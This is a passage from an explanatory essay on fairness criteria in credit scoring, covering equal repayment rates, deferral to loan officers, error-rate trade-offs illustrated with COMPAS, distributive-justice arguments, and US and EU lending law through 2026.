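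The lender can earn a little more where the two curves cross, with p at 90.3% and q at 53%. It accepts 857 people from Group 1 and about 563 from Group 2, for a profit of $733. Each group is now at its own best pair, so nobody loses out to a riskier member of the same group, although applicants at the cutoff still face a lottery. Baumann and colleagues prove that the best rule under sufficiency is unfair within every group but one, and they treat a crossing like this as an exception, though it is the most profitable choice in the invented population.

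This is still a strange way to lend, because the lender accepts 57 members of Group 1 with a score of 0.60 and refuses about 37 members of Group 2 with a score of 0.85.

Benger and Ligett tested their method on COMPAS. They used a fifth of the data to convert the scores into probabilities and the rest to estimate how the scores were distributed in each group. The most accurate rule that satisfied sufficiency was right 67.7% of the time, compared with 68.1% for the most accurate rule of any kind. It was very close to simply labelling white defendants high-risk from a score of 7 and other defendants from a score of 6. Of all the rules that satisfied sufficiency, the most accurate one also came closest to separation.

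A loss of 0.4 percentage points in accuracy can understate the harm to a lender, because accuracy weights all mistakes equally, while some mistakes lose the lender more money than others. In the invented population, moving from the single cutoff to the crossing point lowers accuracy from 78.5% to 77.8% and profit by 8%. The lender would also be relying on its score to estimate q, so if the score is wrong for rejected applicants, the lender could give up this accuracy and profit and still fail sufficiency.

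### Deferring some decisions

Canetti and colleagues propose a way to equalise both rates across groups without accepting riskier people ahead of safer ones. The lender uses two cutoffs for each group. It accepts applicants above the upper cutoff, rejects those below the lower one, and defers the rest to a second decision-maker, such as a loan officer. Moving the upper cutoff changes only the repayment rate among the accepted, and moving the lower one changes only the would-repay rate among the rejected. The lender can therefore set each cutoff separately, as long as the upper one doesn't fall below the lower one. If it does, the lender moves them apart and adjusts the other group's cutoffs so that the rates still match. The method requires a score that is calibrated within each group and takes the same values in every group.

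In the invented population, it could work like this:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 800, of whom 740 repay (92.5%) | 400, of whom 370 repay (92.5%) |
| Deferred | 100, all with a score of 0.60 | 200, all with a score of 0.85 |
| Rejected | 100, of whom 50 would repay (50%) | 400, of whom 200 would repay (50%) |

The lender's decisions so far satisfy sufficiency, and it has deferred only 15% of applications, but the deferred applicants still need an answer. If the loan officer sees the same scores and applies the original cutoff of 0.80, all 200 deferred applicants from Group 2 get a loan and all 100 from Group 1 are refused. The final decisions are then the same as under the single cutoff, and the repayment rates are again 92.5% and 90%.

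A better-informed loan officer doesn't restore equality either. If the officer knew which deferred applicants would repay, accepted borrowers would repay at 93.0% in Group 1 and 94.7% in Group 2, while 36% and 47% of rejected applicants, respectively, would have repaid. Canetti and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only the decisions that aren't deferred. They suggest that the whole process might still count as fair if the second decision-maker never made mistakes, but that would be a judgement about the procedure, since the final rates could still differ between groups.

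Deferral can also equalise the true and false positive rates among the people who aren't deferred. The lender defers enough people at each score to leave both groups with the same distribution of scores. In data on 5,278 COMPAS defendants, equalising these as well as the first two rates required deferring between about 25% and 36% of cases, depending on which group's cases were deferred. Equalising only the first two required deferring less than 20%. Many of the deferred defendants had very high or very low scores, so the second decision-maker would have received cases that the score had already predicted with some confidence.

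Deferral also has drawbacks for applicants. Canetti and colleagues mention that a delayed loan may be especially hard on poorer applicants, including those very likely to repay. In the example, the lender defers 20% of Group 2 and 10% of Group 1, and the deferred Group 2 applicants are good risks who would have been accepted immediately under a single cutoff.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines a related policy for consumer credit, in which a model withholds its prediction whenever it is too uncertain. Predictions tend to be less certain for groups with thin or patchy credit histories, so their members would go to manual review more often, wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they got. Two people who are equally likely to repay could go through different processes because the model had less data on one person's group. The loan officer also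 can't foresee repayment any better than the model can, and under this policy doesn't get the model's estimate. Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, though they acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether this leads to better decisions.

Which cases a model defers can also affect how well people judge them. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three standard deferral methods on chest X-rays, where only about 3% of the training images showed the condition. When the methods deferred about 10% of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with the condition. The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies that a model had deferred. People who got a very lopsided set made more mistakes on the more common type of galaxy than people who got a balanced set. They may have expected a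 more even mix and begun to doubt correct answers.

A loan officer could face a similarly lopsided set of cases, although judging loan applications is quite different from classifying galaxies. In the example, 85% of the deferred applicants from Group 2 would repay, as would 60% of those from Group 1. An officer who expected about half of the deferred applicants to default would be too harsh on both groups, and Group 2 would lose more loans that would have been repaid.

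## Whether fairness or lending law requires equal repayment

In the invented population, equalising repayment rates costs the lender money and denies loans to people who would have repaid them. A lender would still have a reason to do it if fairness required it, and would have to do it if the law did.

### Two arguments for equal repayment

One argument is that an acceptance should mean the same thing whoever receives it. Suppose an investor buys the invented lender's loans without seeing the scores. As before, loans to Group 1 earn 62.5 cents on average and loans to Group 2 earn 50 cents. The investor has a financial reason to pay less for a loan if the borrower belongs to Group 2, and equal repayment rates would remove that reason. Hertweck and Heitz mention the related idea that people might see equal repayment among accepted men and women as proof that the decisions aren't systematically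 biased.

The investor also no longer has a reason to consider group membership if the lender shares the scores. A loan to someone with a score of 0.85 earns 25 cents on average in either group, so knowing the borrower's group doesn't help the investor predict the average return. The argument therefore supports sharing a calibrated score at least as much as it supports changing who gets a loan.

The other argument is that default harms borrowers, and 10% of Group 2's borrowers default compared with 7.5% of Group 1's. A lender may seem to be taking less care of one group if that group's default rate is a third higher. This is a serious worry when a lender really does lend carelessly to one group. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a National Consumer Law Center press release, Rouzer (2026) complains that some lenders target women with predatory products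 such as subprime loans. A high default rate may be the clearest sign of such lending in a file of funded loans.

The hypothetical lender isn't careless, because a borrower with a score of 0.85 has a 15% chance of defaulting in either group. The 400-approval rule lowers Group 2's average default rate only by refusing 200 borrowers with that score, and the 400 who still get loans are as likely to default as before.

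### Objections and replies

Equal repayment doesn't show that the lender used equal standards, since the 400-approval rule achieves it with a double standard. A supporter who replies that the criterion is meant to measure results, not standards, still has to justify why 200 people in Group 2 should lose their loans when people in Group 1 with the same score keep theirs. Supporters could more easily defend treating a repayment gap as a reason to investigate, using the lender's scores or its marginal borrowers, but equal repayment would then no longer be a requirement.

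The criterion also doesn't depend on how many people get loans. If the lender accepted only 40 members of Group 2, 30 with a score of 0.95 and 10 with a score of 0.85, they would repay at 92.5%, the same rate as Group 1's 800 borrowers. A lender can detect this gap by monitoring acceptance rates as well. But if it has to equalise both rates, it can do so by accepting 400 people from each group at a repayment rate of 92.5%, which halves Group 1's loans and gives Group 2 no more than it had under the 400-approval rule.

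Another complaint is that equal repayment takes existing differences in risk as given. Group 2 may have fewer applicants at 0.95 because of past discrimination in jobs or housing, and the criterion does nothing to correct for this. Hertweck and Heitz report that several researchers favour equal acceptance rates when unjust circumstances caused the differences between groups. One of the papers they cite adds that the correction mustn't harm the group it is supposed to help. That condition matters for loans, because to raise Group 2's acceptance rate to 80%, the lender would have to accept all 200 of its applicants at 0.60, and 80 of them would default. A good reply to the complaint, then, is that lending to people who can't repay is a poor remedy for unequal wealth. But this reply only supports paying attention to risk, which a single cutoff also does, and not equal repayment in particular.

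I would expect applicants themselves to object that some creditworthy people don't get loans. Under the 400-approval rule, the lender refuses 370 of the 740 people in Group 2 who would repay, compared with 110 of 850 in Group 1. Supporters can answer that nobody can identify these people in advance, and that full sufficiency also covers rejected applicants. However, it compares the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid, while the complaint is about the share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender rejects, which is one minus the true positive rate.

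### Why equal repayment conflicts with equal error rates

As the first section showed, a lender that sometimes lends to defaulters can't equalise both repayment rates and error rates when base rates differ. An identity in Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* shows how far apart the error rates must be. It comes from rearranging the first section's formula for the repayment rate, with π again the base rate and p the repayment rate among the accepted:

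FPR = π / (1 − π) × (1 − p) / p × TPR

The first factor is the odds that a member of the group would repay, about 5.7 to 1 in Group 1 and 2.8 to 1 in Group 2. If borrowers in both groups repay at the same rate, the second factor is the same for both, so the ratio of the false positive rate to the true positive rate must be about twice as high in Group 1 as in Group 2.

The table shows what happens to the error rates when the lender equalises repayment at 92.5%.

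| | Group 1 | Group 2, one cutoff of 0.80 | Group 2, equal repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment rate among the accepted | 92.5% | 90% | 92.5% |
| True positive rate | 87.1% | 73.0% | 50.0% |
| False positive rate | 40.0% | 23.1% | 11.5% |

Closing a 2.5-percentage-point gap in repayment rates widens the gap in true positive rates from 14 to 37 points. Equalising the error rates would instead widen the repayment gap. If Group 2 had Group 1's true and false positive rates, only 86.1% of its borrowers would repay.

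A lender can equalise the repayment rate and one of the error rates. For example, it could keep approving 400 people from Group 2 and accept about 459 of the 800 people it now accepts from Group 1, chosen at random. The repayment rate would be 92.5% and the true positive rate 50% in both groups. But the false positive rates would still differ, at 23% in Group 1 and 11.5% in Group 2, and about 341 more people in Group 1 would be refused loans.

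The dispute over COMPAS made this conflict widely known. In ProPublica's data, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants labelled high-risk were arrested again, so the label was about equally predictive for both groups. Yet among defendants who were not arrested again, the tool had labelled 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants high-risk. Overall, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. Given these base rates, the identity implies that even if the label had been equally predictive for both groups and had identified the same share of those later arrested, the false positive rate for black defendants would still have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

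The actual ratio was about 1.9, so different base rates made a conflict unavoidable but don't explain all of it. The tool also labelled a larger share of the black defendants who were later arrested, 72% compared with 52%.

A false positive in COMPAS is a person whom the tool wrongly labels as dangerous. The closest equivalent harm in lending is a false negative, a creditworthy person who doesn't get a loan, so the true positive rate matters more to applicants than the false positive rate.

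### When equality among the accepted matters morally

Hertweck and Heitz point out that choosing between conflicting criteria requires a moral justification, because the choice can't be made on mathematical grounds alone. In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023) break that justification into four choices: how much a decision benefits or harms people, which groups to compare, which people have an equal claim to the benefit, and what makes a distribution just.

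Their framework helps to identify what someone must believe to treat equal repayment as a moral requirement. Suppose a repaid loan is worth b to the borrower and a default is worth d, which is negative. The average benefit to accepted members of a group is then

d + (b − d) × p

If b and d are the same for both groups, equal repayment rates give accepted members of each group the same average benefit. Justice therefore requires equal repayment rates if loans and defaults affect both groups alike, if acceptance is what gives people an equal claim to that benefit, and if justice means equality.

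The first of these assumptions is hard to accept for loans. Baumann and colleagues mention deservingness, need and merit as possible grounds for a claim. Acceptance is none of these, because it is the lender's own decision. Someone the lender wrongly refused has at least as good a claim as someone it accepted. The assumption is more plausible when selection is a burden, as in police searches. Police can justify a search only by the chance of finding something, so the people they search can reasonably object if searches of their group succeed less often. Even then, because of infra-marginality, the lower success rate may not mean that police applied a lower standard to that group.

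The second assumption can fail too. A default may do more damage to someone with no savings or family to fall back on. If such people are more common in one group, equal repayment rates leave that group worse off.

To see how much depends on the third assumption, suppose a repaid loan is worth 1 to the borrower, a default −2 and a refusal 0.

| Rule | Average per borrower, Group 1 | Average per borrower, Group 2 | Average per applicant, Group 1 | Average per applicant, Group 2 |
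|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff of 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Equal repayment at 92.5% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Equal repayment at 90% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.42 |

Both ways of equalising repayment make one group of applicants worse off and neither group better off. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality, and Baumann and colleagues list it among the limitations of standard fairness criteria. Among the alternatives they describe, maximin requires the rule that is best for the worst-off group, prioritarianism gives extra weight to that group's benefits, and sufficientarianism requires only that every group reach some minimum. Sufficientarianism is unrelated to statistical sufficiency.

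With these values, no rule based on the lender's score does better for Group 2 than the single cutoff, so maximin permits the single cutoff and prioritarianism prefers it to the other two rules. If defaults were much more harmful, loans at 0.85 would hurt borrowers on average in both groups, and the lender should then raise the cutoff for everyone.

Brian Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that a perfectly fair predictor can violate equal predictive value. He imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor forecasts heads for everyone whose coin is more likely to land heads than tails. If the coins in one room are more lopsided, forecasts of heads come true more often there, even though the predictor treats everyone identically and uses all available information. Of the criteria Hedden considers,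 only calibration within groups holds in this example. For lending, this supports comparing repayment rates among people with the same score and counts against requiring equal repayment rates among everyone accepted.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that predictive parity is about what we should believe about people rather than how we should treat them, which is the subject of fairness. She considers a difference in the balance of errors a better sign of unfairness. Hedden and Hellman disagree about error rates, but neither treats equal repayment among accepted borrowers as a requirement of fairness.

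### What American lending law compares

The most relevant federal statutes are the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which covers all kinds of credit, and the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other housing finance. ECOA, in the text reproduced by OpenJurist, forbids lenders to discriminate against an applicant on the basis of race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, in which a lender treats people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, in which a neutral policy harms one group more without adequate justification.

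Disparate treatment is judged by comparing similarly situated applicants. The Federal Reserve's edition of the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, the regulation that implements ECOA, gives the example of a lender that relaxes its standards for a white applicant but not for a similar minority applicant. This is illegal even if the lender didn't consciously intend to discriminate. The lender can defend itself by showing a legitimate reason for the difference, such as a difference in creditworthiness.

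Bank examiners look especially closely at marginal applicants. The federal agencies' *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009) tell them to compare applicants who narrowly missed approval with those who narrowly got it, because lenders have the most room for favouritism in close cases. Under the 400-approval rule, an examiner would find 200 rejected members of Group 2 with the same score as 200 accepted members of Group 1. The examiner could not detect this from the repayment rates, which are equal. Under the single cutoff, every rejected applicant has a lower score than every accepted one, so there would be no such pairs.

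Under Regulation B, a lender that wants to use age in its scoring system must keep testing whether the system still predicts risk. The commentary suggests checking the delinquency rate in each score interval. This resembles a calibration check, but the commentary doesn't call for a separate check for each group.

Some of the rules can even create repayment gaps. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6* allows a scoring system to use age, but requires it to treat applicants aged 62 or over at least as favourably as younger ones. If older applicants were riskier than otherwise similar younger ones, the lender couldn't give them lower scores for it, so those it accepted might repay less often. The same commentary requires lenders to judge income from part-time work, alimony or public assistance by the applicant's own circumstances rather than by group statistics.

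Disparate-impact cases usually begin with acceptance rates. Compliance staff often divide one group's acceptance rate by another's to get the adverse impact ratio. They borrowed this measure from employment law, where federal guidelines issued in 1978 treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. The ratio in the invented population is 60% / 80%, or 0.75. Under the 400-approval rule it falls to 0.50, so a lender that equalised repayment would look much worse by this measure.

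A low ratio doesn't settle a case. Under the test that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) adopted for housing in 2013, and HUD (2023) reinstated, the argument has three stages:

1. The person challenging a policy shows that it causes a discriminatory effect.
2. The lender shows that the policy is necessary for a substantial, legitimate interest.
3. The challenger can still win by showing that a less discriminatory policy would serve that interest.

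The hypothetical lender has a strong case at the second stage, because its score is accurate and its cutoff is where loans stop being profitable. At the third stage, a challenger might propose a cutoff of 0.60. The acceptance rates would then be 95% and 80%, a ratio of 0.84, but profit would fall from $800 to $450. The lender does not have to show at any stage that its borrowers in each group repay at the same rate.

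### Disparate impact in December 2026

The CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which appeared on April 22 and took effect on July 21. As of early December, the official commentary stated that ECOA prohibits neutral practices only when a lender designs or applies neutral criteria as proxies, intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic.

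Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the agency had never taken this position in the nearly 50 years since ECOA began. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged.

Courts may disagree with the CFPB's reading, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued in federal court to overturn the changes. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second such lawsuit. Meanwhile, ECOA protects lenders from civil liability for actions that follow the official commentary in good faith.

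That protection applies only to ECOA. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes that the new rule does not affect disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act or similar state laws. Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* (2026) recounts that the Supreme Court allowed such claims under the Fair Housing Act in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), by five votes to four.

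In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed removing its disparate-impact rules. The proposal was not yet final in late April, when Lehman (2026) explained in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that, if it became final, courts would decide these claims without HUD's test. Removing the rules wouldn't overturn the Supreme Court's decision, so a mortgage lender can still face a disparate-impact claim that a car lender could not face under the current Regulation B.

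On September 17, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections, including those in lending, remain enforceable (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

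### Default rates as evidence

Becker's argument for studying defaults and profits is somewhat stronger now that ECOA cases depend more on proving disparate treatment, because outsiders can rarely see the variables a lender used to compare applicants. If Gaebler and Goel's combined test indicates that a lender held one group to a higher standard, a court could reasonably ask the lender to explain.

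Default rates are weaker evidence in the lender's favour. A higher default rate among Group 2's borrowers doesn't rule out discrimination against Group 2, because mild discrimination can leave such a gap in place, as the debate over FHA mortgages showed.

Even a convincing finding may not prove a violation. In an earlier example, the lender's scores were 10 points too low for everyone in Group 2, so members of that group needed a higher true chance of repaying to get a loan. If a neutral model produced those scores by accident, the lender has arguably applied the same criteria to everyone. On the CFPB's current reading, ECOA wouldn't prohibit this. A mortgage applicant could still try a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, and the repayment records would help show that the score excluded good borrowers without a business reason.

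### Why cutoffs by group are legally risky

To equalise repayment rates, a lender would usually need different rules for different groups. Regulation B forbids lenders to consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, except as the law otherwise permits or requires (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017). Under the commentary in force since July 2026, age is the only protected characteristic that may be used as a variable in a credit score. A lender using the 400-approval rule would refuse someone in Group 2 and accept someone in Group 1 with the same score, which is close to a textbook case of disparate treatment.

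Replacing race with a correlated variable, such as the applicant's neighbourhood, might not help. If the lender chose that variable to change the results for one race, the variable could fall under the commentary's exception for intentional proxies.

Regulation B lets lenders consider protected characteristics in special purpose credit programs, which extend credit to people who might otherwise not get it. But the 2026 rule restricts these programs. They would also be an odd justification for the 400-approval rule, because that rule reduces lending to the group with the lower acceptance rate.

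### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, unless their purpose is to detect fraud. Its requirements include risk management, human oversight, and checks of training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Lenders must also assess how their use of the system could affect people's fundamental rights. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties for credit scoring until December 2, 2027.

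The Act doesn't prescribe a statistical definition of fairness, so a lender could comply without equal repayment rates. Separate EU directives forbid indirect discrimination by race or sex in access to services, including credit. They allow a neutral practice that puts one group at a disadvantage if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. As in the American test for disparate impact, the lender would have to justify a cutoff that excludes more of Group 2, and an accurate score would be the lender's main defence.
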